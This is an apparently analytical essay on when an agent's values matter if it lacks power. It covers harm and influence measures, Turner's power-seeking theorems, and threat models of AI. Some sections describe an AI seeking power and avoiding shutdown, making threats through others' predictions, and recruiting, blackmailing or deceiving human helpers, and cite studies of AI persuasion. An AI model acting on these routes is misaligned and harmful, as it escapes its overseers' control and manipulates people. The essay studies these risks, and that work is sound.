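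A long record of successful containment is less reassuring when the contained agent can look for weaknesses. A sea wall that has held for fifty years will probably hold next year, because the sea doesn't search for weak points. But a prisoner may have spent fifty years studying the lock on his cell, and an AI whose capabilities are growing raises a similar worry.

It is hard to check whether fear is still restraining someone. A prison governor can test a cell door every evening, but a coward whose fear depends on his faith could lose that faith without anyone noticing. Lack of opportunity is easy to see but also easy to mistake for good character, since anyone alone on an island will have a clean record when there is nobody to harm.

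Incapacity is the most reliable of the four, provided it covers everything the agent might do. Barry points out that dispositions usually come in clusters. For example, a vase that would shatter on the floor would also break under a hammer. Someone who wants to hit people probably also wants to frighten them and turn others against them, and paralysis may prevent only the hitting.

### What the chances add up to

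One way to compare blocked agents is to multiply the chance that the block fails in a given year by the harm that would follow. Suppose the prisoner has a 1 in 100 chance of getting out each year, and would certainly kill his brother if he did. The expected harm is

0.01 × 1 death = 0.01 deaths per year.

If his chance of getting out stays at 1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. If he is working on the lock, so that the chance rises by one percentage point a year, from 1% in the first year to 10% in the tenth, he has about a 43% chance of getting out within ten years.

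If the hater has a one in a million chance of recovering each year and would then kill three people, his expected harm is 0.000003 deaths per year, less than a three-thousandth of the prisoner's. He is therefore much less dangerous than the prisoner, even though he may be more malicious.

A prisoner behind a better lock can still be more dangerous. A second prisoner, for example, would poison a city's water and kill 1,000 people if he escaped, but his lock has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. His expected harm is 0.1 deaths per year, ten times that of the man who hates his brother. A third prisoner who wishes nobody ill would add almost no danger, even if his door were open. An agent's values therefore affect the danger as long as the block has some chance of failing.

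### A paralysed prisoner in court

Officials who decide whether to release very sick prisoners rarely have figures like these. Human Rights Watch (2012) describes a Texas parole official who worried that a prisoner near death might miraculously recover and commit a serious crime, but who cited no statistics on how often that happens.

California judges considered the case of a man rather like Benn's hater. Steven Martinez was serving a sentence of 157 years to life for kidnapping and raping a woman when two other inmates attacked him in 2001. A stab wound to the neck left him paralysed in all four limbs, with no chance of regaining movement. Unlike the hater, he could still talk, and he insulted and threatened his nurses. He told one that she was lucky he couldn't walk.

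In 2010 an appeal court held in *Martinez v. Board of Parole Hearings* that there was some evidence Martinez could still threaten the public. Scotland, the presiding judge, wrote that Martinez "may seek the aid of others" to harm people who irritated him. The majority also cited a 22-year-old newspaper story about a disabled man accused of shooting his new wife by pulling a string with his mouth to fire a gun. The dissenting judge replied that with a good search engine you can prove anything, including that pigs can fly, according to the ABA Journal's *Court Crafts 'Dangerous Quadriplegic' Doctrine Despite 'Pigs Fly' Dissent*.

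That judge, Sims, thought the evidence should have to show a "reasonable possibility" of a threat. He read the majority as accepting any possibility, however remote, and thought nobody would ever get out of prison under that standard. The majority called this an exaggeration.

California's legislators then passed a medical parole law that covers only threats a prisoner would "reasonably" pose. In the California Court of Appeal's *In re Martinez* (2012), different judges applied the law and ruled for Martinez. They reasoned that he could harm someone only by persuading another person to do it, and found no evidence that the conditions of his release would make that a reasonable possibility. The state then agreed to release him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court order forces state to release ‘repulsive’ inmate* (2012). The law also lets the parole board return someone to custody if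 their condition improves enough, so the board can keep checking after release whether that condition still prevents them from acting.

The two courts differed because they applied different laws, not because they judged Martinez's character differently. The second law required judges to consider how likely the harm was, which seems the better approach because almost everyone poses some remote threat. But the second court may have been too quick to say that he could hurt people only through someone else, since he could frighten nurses without help. In a letter with more than forty signatures, nursing staff complained that he had repeatedly terrorised them. His lawyer said that he was lashing out because the staff neglected and abused him.

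### Attempts that could not succeed

Criminal law can punish people who try to do harm in ways that couldn't have worked. A pickpocket might reach into an empty pocket, or a man might shoot at a bed because he wrongly thinks his enemy is in it. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, both can be guilty of an attempt if their conduct would have been a crime had the facts been as they believed.

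*§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes the drafters' explanation of this choice, which describes earlier law as divided over whether to focus on the dangerousness of the conduct or of the person. The drafters decided that the proper focus was "the actor's disposition". This makes sense for the pickpocket, since the next pocket he tries may have a wallet in it.

Section 5.05(2) of the Code makes a narrow exception for conduct so inherently unlikely to lead to a crime that neither the conduct nor the person presents a public danger that would justify the usual grade of offence. The court must then convict the person of a less serious grade of crime, and it may dismiss the case only in extreme cases. The Arkansas statute, which PocketLaw's *Mitigation* reproduces, goes further and gives the defendant a complete defence if the conduct was inherently unlikely to result in a crime and neither the conduct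 nor the defendant presents a public danger that warrants criminal liability.

A man who sticks pins in a doll to kill his neighbour might qualify for leniency under either rule. The pickpocket wouldn't, because reaching into pockets is an effective way to steal. But although the pins are harmless, the man is still a danger to the public if he is likely to buy a gun when he sees his neighbour alive the next morning.

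All these people have at least done something. The law of attempts doesn't cover wishes, however nasty, so a prosecutor would have no case against the hater Benn describes. But the prisoner who tries his cell door every night could be charged with attempted escape.

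## Why an agent that cannot affect anything cannot harm

The prisoner who tries his cell door every night can at least rattle it. Benn's paralysed hater can't do even that, and the argument that he is harmless is short:

1. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If everything an agent could do leads to the same results, then nothing it does makes anyone worse off.
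3. So the agent harms nobody by acting, whatever it wants.
4. So its values make no difference to anyone.

The last step also assumes that an agent's values affect other people only through what the agent does. That is usually true, but not if people fear the agent or can predict its behavior.

### How much values can matter

Let U be the welfare of other people, and let E[U | a] be the welfare we should expect if the agent takes action a. This is an average over everything that might happen next, in which likelier outcomes count for more. The agent's influence is the gap between the best and the worst it can do:

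influence = max E[U | a] − min E[U | a].

The maximum and minimum cover every action open to the agent, including doing nothing. An action can also be a whole plan, such as writing to someone every Sunday until they reply.

An agent's values affect which action it picks. Suppose that with kind values it would take each action a with probability k(a). Expected welfare would then be

Σ k(a) · E[U | a],

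which is a weighted average of the figures for the separate actions. With malevolent values the agent would choose differently, which gives a weighted average of the same figures with different weights. An average can't be higher than the highest figure or lower than the lowest, so both averages lie between the minimum and the maximum. The difference between them therefore can't be larger than the influence:

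|E[U | kind] − E[U | malevolent]| ≤ influence.

If the influence is zero, swapping the agent's values for any others changes nothing. This holds even if the agent isn't clever or rational, as with Barry's deluded Satan, who sends gentle rain when he means to send hurricanes. But the influence is only an upper limit on how much values matter. They matter that much only if the agent would reliably pick the best action with one set of values and the worst with the other.

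### A hater, a prisoner and a head of state

Suppose we measure welfare in good days of other people's lives, gained or lost compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Benn's hater can gloat, daydream or wish people well without affecting anyone's day. The prisoner may now send one letter to his brother. An apology would give the brother three good days, a request for money would spoil one day, and a threat would ruin his week. A head of state could pay for vaccinations that save 10,000 people, take money from clinics to build a palace and cause 500 deaths, or start a war that kills 100,000. If each death means 10,000 lost days, or about 27 years, the vaccinations would save 100 million days, the palace would take away 5 million, and the war would take away 1 billion.

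| | Kind | Indifferent | Malevolent | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed hater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner with one letter | +3 | −1 | −7 | 10 |
| Head of state | +100 million | −5 million | −1,000 million | 1,100 million |

Turning a malevolent head of state into a kind one is worth 110 million times as much as doing the same for the prisoner. Anyone with limited time for checking people's values should therefore start with the head of state. That priority is the most sensible part of the view that only capable agents need good values.

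The figures for indifference depend on what else the agent wants. This head of state wants a palace, but one who cared just as little about other people and wanted to be remembered as a great healer might pay for the vaccinations.

The figures also depend on which actions we count as available. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. They assign a value of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to Bob's injury and 0 to a crash into the vehicle. The manufacturer says the car could only hit the fence or the vehicle, which makes its influence on Bob 0.5. Bob says it could also have alerted him, and that he would have swerved safely around the vehicle. If he is right, the car's influence was 1. Overlooking an option can therefore make an inspector underestimate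 an agent's influence, but not overestimate it.

### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose a man's only power is to decide which of his two neighbours gets toothache for a week. Total welfare is the same either way, so he has no influence on it. But if he picks one of them, Anna, because he hates her, he has harmed her. We therefore have to work out an agent's influence on each person separately.

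Even for one person, two actions with the same average outcome can differ in whether they cause harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both result in 80% of patients surviving, but only the second kills some people who would have recovered without treatment.

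Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action, such as not treating the patient. Expected harm is the average of

max{0, U(default) − U(actual)},

so it counts the cases in which the patient would have done better under the default and ignores the others. Expected benefit is the same thing in reverse. They prove that

E[U | action] − E[U | default] = expected benefit − expected harm.

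A doctor can choose only between two treatments. The first has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. The second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both raise the chance of survival by 0.3, so the doctor's choice does not affect the patient's expected welfare. But a malevolent doctor might choose the second because he likes the idea of killing someone.

The argument's second premise therefore has to mean that each person would fare the same whatever the agent did, however everything else turned out. Equal averages are not enough. Benn's hater meets this stricter condition. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, he does no harm by acting, because the actual outcome and the default outcome never differ.

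### Harm that makes no difference

The first premise has a problem too. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold civilian refugees. Rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it, so the refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing. The drone left them no worse off than they would otherwise have been, but most people would say that it harmed them.

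Cases like this are one reason the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the concept. Beckers and colleagues think a better account of causation can save it. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome instead of a better one for that person, and the outcome is also worse than some default level of welfare. Their test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The rebels never attacked the refugees, because the drone got there first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

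Richens and colleagues handle a similar case by looking only at an action's direct effects. In it, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft also prevented Eve's, but if we ignore that side effect, Bob lost his clubs because of Alice.

The two groups disagree about other cases. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a very rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues say the doctor harmed the patient. They object that, under the definition Richens and colleagues use, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition Beckers and colleagues use classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple cases.

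Neither side's reasoning implies that Benn's hater is harmful. His gloating has no effect on anyone else, so it would hurt nobody whichever facts about his ward we held fixed. The argument therefore works for an agent with no effects on others, but not for one whose effects merely make no difference in the end. The drone did kill the refugees. If it had been kinder, it would have spared them and the rebels would have killed them instead, so its values affected who killed them but not whether they survived.

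### Measuring options instead of welfare

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which leaves welfare out altogether. As the introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it measures how much an agent's actions could affect what its own sensors detect later. Formally, it is a channel capacity, which is the most information that one thing can carry about another:

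empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is the agent's actions, S is its later sensor readings and I is the information they share, in bits. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it will do. If an agent can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If every action leads to the same next state, its empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out.

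An agent with no empowerment sounds like the powerless agent in the argument, but it differs in two ways. The first is that the usual measure of empowerment counts only effects the agent can perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Pushing the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment, even if the box injures someone. An agent with no empowerment could therefore still do a lot of damage.

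The other difference is that empowerment counts effects nobody cares about. Someone alone in a house with a thousand light switches has a lot of empowerment but may have no influence on anyone's welfare.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make this second difference precise. They use a version of empowerment that covers everything that happens and not just what the agent senses. They also define "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. Since a goal reaches the world only through the agent's actions, they can prove that

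goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

In terms of information, the influence bound means that nobody could tell from the results whether an agent with zero empowerment is kind or malevolent.

Large empowerment, however, doesn't guarantee that outcomes reflect an agent's goals. In one example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot assists a human who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to pursue it. If the robot lets the human flip seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals, the human has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot achieve any of them. If the robot makes the goals reachable instead, empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits, but the human can achieve any of the four. The mismatch is weaker in less contrived cases. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

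They also consider a case of crossed wires, in which a human with two possible goals initially gets what they want 90% of the time. If someone swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal has the effect of pursuing the other, the human never gets what they want. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the swap, because an observer who knows about it can still work out the goal. Barry's Satan is in much the same position. His values matter to the farmers, but their effects are the opposite of what he intends. If he became kind and tried to send the farmers rain, they might get a hurricane.

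All these measures describe one agent at a time. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent version doesn't extend directly to several agents that affect each other. Suppose two officers must both turn their keys to launch a missile. If each is certain not to turn his key, neither can launch it by changing only his own decision, so each has no influence individually, even though the two together could launch it.

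### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power because it is useful for many goals, and someone in restraints has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

They describe a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a score. The power an agent has in state s is

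POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count, and E is now an average over many possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction turns the rest into an average per step.

Suppose each state's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck forever in one state then has a power of 1/2, because that is the state's average score. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random scores. So an agent with no choices still has a power above zero. Similarly, Benn's hater gets some of what he wants whenever a nurse slips on a wet floor, though he did nothing to cause it.

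We can get closer to measuring influence by subtracting the worst the agent could do from the best. This gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for the agent with two options and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for the stuck agent. But this is still the agent's influence over its own goals, which could be very large even if the agent had no influence over other people.

### An AI in the other half of the universe

Turner describes such an agent in a forum post, *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. The universe has two halves. You live in the left half, and you give an AI in the right half a goal. After that, nothing in either half can affect the other.

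Suppose the AI chooses its actions by what they will cause, as causal decision theory recommends. Nothing it does can change your half, so what happens there adds the same constant to its evaluation of every action. It therefore has no reason to kill you or take your resources, and it couldn't even if it wanted to. Turner argues that the danger from a power-seeking AI depends on its surroundings as well as its goals.

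Its values still determine what happens in the right half. If you wanted that half to be full of happy people but described your wishes badly, you might get something worthless. As one commenter pointed out, an AI on its own may still want to preserve itself, improve its mind and acquire resources. It could become enormously powerful, in Turner and colleagues' sense, without having any influence on you.

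Some readers doubted that the stakes were lower. One argued that a badly designed AI in the right half is still a disaster if you care what happens there, and that if you don't, you have lowered the stakes only by not caring. That seems right about how much the AI's values matter, but it doesn't show that the AI threatens you, just as you can reasonably care about a famine on another continent without being in danger of starving.

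Turner also grants that the AI could simulate people and torture them, which is awkward for the argument's first premise. The simulated people would not otherwise have existed, so it isn't clear that the AI has made them worse off. On a strict reading, the AI might fill half a universe with misery without harming anyone. Most people would take that as a reason to think its values matter for more than the harm it does.

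So before calling an agent powerless, we need to ask whom it has no power over. The AI cannot influence anyone in the left half, but it has a great deal of influence over anyone it creates in the right half.

### Harm by doing nothing

A lifeguard who does nothing while a swimmer drowns seems to have harmed her. This is consistent with the argument because he could have saved her, and his influence is the difference between saving her and doing nothing. A paralysed man who watches the same swimmer drown has no way to save her, so he has not failed to do anything.

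It is harder to say when failing to help counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. If Batman doesn't tip a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is more natural to say that he harmed the waiter. Beckers and colleagues explain the difference with a default, the level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect.

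The influence bound avoids this dispute because it counts the difference between helping and not helping, whatever we call it. This matters for agents that can only help. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans and recommends surgery when it finds a tumour. The system can't operate, but if it misses an operable tumour, the patient may die. If it wanted patients to die, it could act on that aim just by not reporting their tumours.

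### Harm by being there

The nurses on the hater's ward may be afraid of him, and a prison has to pay people to guard the prisoner. The fear and the expense don't depend on what either man does today.

The argument compares an agent's options only with each other, so it leaves out bad effects that are the same whichever option the agent takes. We can find those only by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent is absent or has different values. Richens and colleagues note that their definition of harm can apply to events as well as actions, so we can ask whether the hater's arrival on the ward made the nurses worse off.

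Fear also breaks the assumption that values reach people only through actions. Let D be the most that a change of values could affect other people's welfare while the agent's action stayed the same. Swapping one set of values for another can then change expected welfare by as much as

influence + D.

Suppose that four nurses know from the hater's past that he is malicious, and that each loses five good days a year to worrying about it. His influence is zero, but D is 20 days a year, twice the prisoner's influence with his letter.

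But the nurses are reacting to what they believe about him. They would lose the same twenty days if he were kind and they wrongly thought him hateful, and they would lose none if he were hateful but everyone thought him kind. His real values matter in this way only if other people have some idea what they are. It also seems wrong to say that he harms the nurses just by lying there, even though his presence leaves them worse off.

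### Influence through prediction

Turner mentions that an AI in the other half of the universe, if it didn't follow causal decision theory, might commit itself to making things as bad as possible for humans unless it gets what it wants from the left half. He sets this aside as beside the point of his post, but it is a problem for the argument, because such a commitment might affect people the AI can't reach.

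Suppose the AI wants people in your half to build monuments, so it decides to fill its own half with suffering unless they do. It can't tell you this, but you know what goal you gave it and may be able to work out what it will do. If you care about suffering in its half, you have a reason to build monuments. The AI can therefore change what happens in your half without causally affecting it.

An AI that followed causal decision theory would see no point in this threat, because nothing it does can cause you to build a monument. Under some other theories, an agent should choose the policy that works out best given that others may have predicted it. The threat could then make sense, although it would fail against people known never to give in to threats.

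We can fix the influence bound by treating the agent's whole policy as its action and counting the effects of other people's predictions. The AI then has some influence on the left half.

This kind of influence requires an agent to be predictable and to control something people care about. The AI can threaten people in the left half only because they care about what happens in the right half, which it controls. Benn's hater controls nothing, so he can't carry out a threat. Even someone who could predict his every thought would have no reason to give in to him, unless they cared about the thoughts themselves. For example, a devoted mother who guessed what would please him might slash a neighbour's tyres.

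### Threat as capability times intent

People who assess military threats have a shorthand for the idea that bad intentions need power: threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, an American political scientist, who wrote it as

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Vandepeer (2011) finds in *Rethinking Threat* that intelligence agencies already thought in these terms before Singer published his formula. He quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero."

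Multiplying capability and intent is better than adding them here. If we added them, the hater would be quite a threat because of his intent alone, and so would a friendly country with a large army. The formula also shows that we can reduce a threat by reducing either capability or intent. Singer, writing about disarmament during the Cold War, wanted countries to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough observes that the threat eventually ended because the Soviet Union collapsed, which removed the intent.

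Singer's own version describes how threatening a country seems, but people often drop the word "estimated" when they repeat it. A government that wrongly estimates its neighbour's intent at zero will see no threat, however many tanks the neighbour has.

The formula also understates the threat from indifference. The head of state who took money from clinics to build a palace did not intend to hurt anyone, but 500 people died. If "intent" means a wish to do harm, the formula puts the threat he posed at zero. This is a serious defect for AI, where the worry is mostly about indifference and misalignment.

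The numbers are also doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world on scales from 0 to 1, but warns that these scales have no common empirical basis and that there is no settled way to weight them. Vandepeer mainly objects that the formula is too simple for terrorist groups, which are much harder to define than states. He applies it to the attacks on the United States in 2001, Bali in 2002 and London in 2005 to show its limits.

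The most important problem for the argument about powerless agents is that the formula treats capability and intent as separate, when hostility may lead a country to build an army. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, points out that earlier models of international relations usually tracked the growth of either weapons or hostility, although common sense suggests that each affects the other.

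Suppose two countries have no weapons, and their hostile intent, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 and 0.1. The formula multiplies capability by intent, so neither is a threat. Now suppose that each year a country's capability grows by a tenth of its intent. After five years the first has a capability of 0.45 and poses a threat of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The second has a capability of 0.05 and poses a threat of 0.005. The first is nine times as hostile but 81 times as threatening, because its greater hostility has also given it nine times the capability.

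Even an agent with no hostile intent may have reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, and in particular to avoid being shut down. They note that their theorems, which are about agents that act optimally in simplified environments, don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But the theorems are a reason to expect that an agent with some power will often have a use for more.

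Betts is still right about an agent with no capability at all, because it has no means of gaining any. Benn's hater, for example, cannot make himself able to walk by wanting to. But a country with no weapons may still have factories that could make them, and the prisoner could use his one letter to ask a locksmith for help escaping.

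## What an agent must lack to be powerless

The prisoner who can write one letter to a locksmith is not quite powerless, even though he can't leave his cell. He might lack any of several things that he would need to hurt his brother:

- Skill: he doesn't know how to pick the lock.
- Access: he has no phone, tools or key.
- Authority: the guards don't take orders from him.
- Allies: nobody outside will do him a favour.
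- Time: he could dig through the wall in a year, but the guards search his cell every week.

Skill is a capability, while the other four depend on opportunity. An AI system can lack the same things. It may write poor code, have no internet connection, need someone's approval for every payment, have no users willing to run an errand for it, or lose its memory when a conversation ends. Different people can supply what is missing. Developers make a system more skilful by training it, but an office administrator who connects it to the company's email gives it more power without improving its skill.

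### Ability and ableness

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from "ableness", which is ability together with opportunity. A strong swimmer in the Sahara has the ability to swim a mile but not the ableness.

Which of these we should ask about depends on why we want to know. If someone is drowning, a good swimmer can help only if she is nearby. But a manager hiring a lifeguard should ask about ability, because the job will put the lifeguard beside a pool. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to give an AI system access to its records should ask what the system could do with that access, rather than what it can do now.

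Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further than Morriss. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents. Their reason is that an agent's performance usually changes when its context does. An accountant with no spreadsheet, colleagues or tax code to consult would do much worse work. That seems right about performance, but a company choosing between two accountants still needs some idea of what each person contributes, because it wants to know which would do better with the same tools and colleagues.

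A lack of one thing usually blocks only some of the ways to do harm. The prisoner needs skill and time to dig through a wall, but he needs only a phone and a friend to have someone else attack his brother. Suppose there are 20 ways he could do it, and the governor is 99% sure of having blocked each one. If the ways are independent, the chance that all of them are blocked is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

which leaves an 18% chance that at least one is open. Real routes aren't independent, because one good wall blocks several of them and one corrupt guard may open several. Still, it is much easier to be confident that a prisoner can't dig than that he can't do anything.

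### Whether a society can withhold power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that debates about AI focus too much on intelligence and too little on power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their plan to split the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability and power, and expects people's jobs to consist increasingly of working with AI and controlling it.

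In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls a conversation that shows why the split is useful. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was no fool, but he could have people arrested because he controlled a party and a secret police, and an equally clever person working in a shoe shop could not have done the same.

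Narayanan and Kapoor think most of what turns an AI's capability into power lies outside the system. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that developers first have to build a model and then turn it into a product. Users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change. Any of these stages can take years. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although modernising it would bring large benefits. A system can't remove such obstacles just by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than many people about AI that gets better at building AI. They also think people can control AI systems without first giving them good values, and that doing so isn't particularly hard.

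If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a society can have very capable systems and still keep them fairly weak, but people have to withhold power from them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes a passage in which they call their thesis a description of AI today, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription is that people should stay in control, and it works only if people follow it.

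Critics doubt that people will. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, responds to one of the essay's examples, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool, which missed two thirds of cases, to explain why institutions adopt AI slowly when mistakes could do serious harm. The forecasters reply that hospitals are among the most cautious adopters, while the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital.

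The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are skilled at using their own systems and face little regulation, so the slow stages may hardly delay them. The forecasters also think that a capable enough system could help its owners remove the obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Capability would then create opportunity, as in Carlsmith's example of the contractor.

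Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that their case for slow economic change doesn't show that misuse will be slow, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They want societies to prepare for misuse with many separate defences, because a policy of denying everyone access to dangerous systems depends on a single barrier that is likely to weaken over time.

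The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power, authority and influence. A hospital may take ten years to give a system the authority to prescribe drugs, but a doctor can give it some influence over a prescription today by asking for its opinion. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI systems as decision-makers in effect even where people formally have the last word, because the systems filter and rank the options people choose from. A society can therefore withhold authority from an AI and still let it affect many decisions.

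### An AI without a body

Many people think an AI can't do much harm as long as nobody puts it in a robot. The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* describes a typical argument for this view, that an AI that exists only on computers has few ways to affect the physical world and wouldn't turn against people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply.

The post's shortest answer, credited to Karl von Wendt, is that a human dictator couldn't invade another country alone either, so he orders other people to drive the tanks.

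This shows that an agent can do enormous harm without a strong body, but it doesn't show that being able to talk is enough. A dictator also has authority, and allies who fear him or profit from him. Most people can talk but couldn't invade a country. The paralysed prisoner Steven Martinez could talk too, but the second court to consider his case still ruled for him. So whether an AI has a body matters less than who would listen to it and what they could do.

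*Memetic Judo #2* suggests several kinds of people who might help an AI. Some would not know they were working for an AI, some would think it was on their side, some would be victims of blackmail, and a few would want to do harm anyway. But the post assumes an AI at least as good as human experts at most work that doesn't require hands, and a system that can barely hold a conversation wouldn't find many helpers.

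The point about servers is better than the point about robots. An AI that needs people to keep the power on has a reason not to kill them all, whatever it thinks of them. But it could still harm them in lesser ways, such as by stealing from them. If it wanted to be free of people, it could also try to reduce its dependence on them, so that dependence might not last.

In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a proposal that people in the AI industry once made. A company would build a very persuasive AI and use it only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. They object that if good arguments were enough, people could present them to politicians now. If persuading politicians took more than that, the AI would have to predict people's reactions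 in detail and steer them, and it could use the same skills for other purposes. They compare this to training a system to drive red cars and counting on it to be unable to drive blue ones.

They make a similar objection to an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Such a system would have very little opportunity to do harm, but they can't think of a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. That is a high standard of usefulness. Mathematicians would be delighted with a machine that only proved theorems, so a system can be valuable without having much power over people. But a system whose output made no difference to anybody would be useless, and a company would have no reason to run it.

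### How persuasive a chatbot can be

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and humans could persuade people with words alone. Their four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They paid the human persuaders well and offered them prizes of up to £1,000.

In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions.

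| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 points |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have said at key moments in their own conversations. The researchers estimated a separate score for each human persuader, and none was higher than the AI average.

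In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speeds and lengths, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models had the same knowledge but less opportunity to use it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can reduce a system's power without making it less capable, but only modestly. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a company can run thousands of copies.

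The result also complicates the argument about red and blue cars. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI far more persuasive than the systems in the experiments, and it would have to understand people deeply. The tested systems seem to have won mostly by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. So some persuasive power doesn't require deep insight into people, and a fairly weak system might have it.

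*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a system can lack many skills and still be good at persuading people. The researchers tested 19 models, one of them small enough to run on a laptop, on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. At each turn they had the small model write at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

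But these systems were persuasive partly because the researchers had given them access to people. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk with the AI, and note that such long conversations would be hard to arrange elsewhere. The effects also faded. When 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

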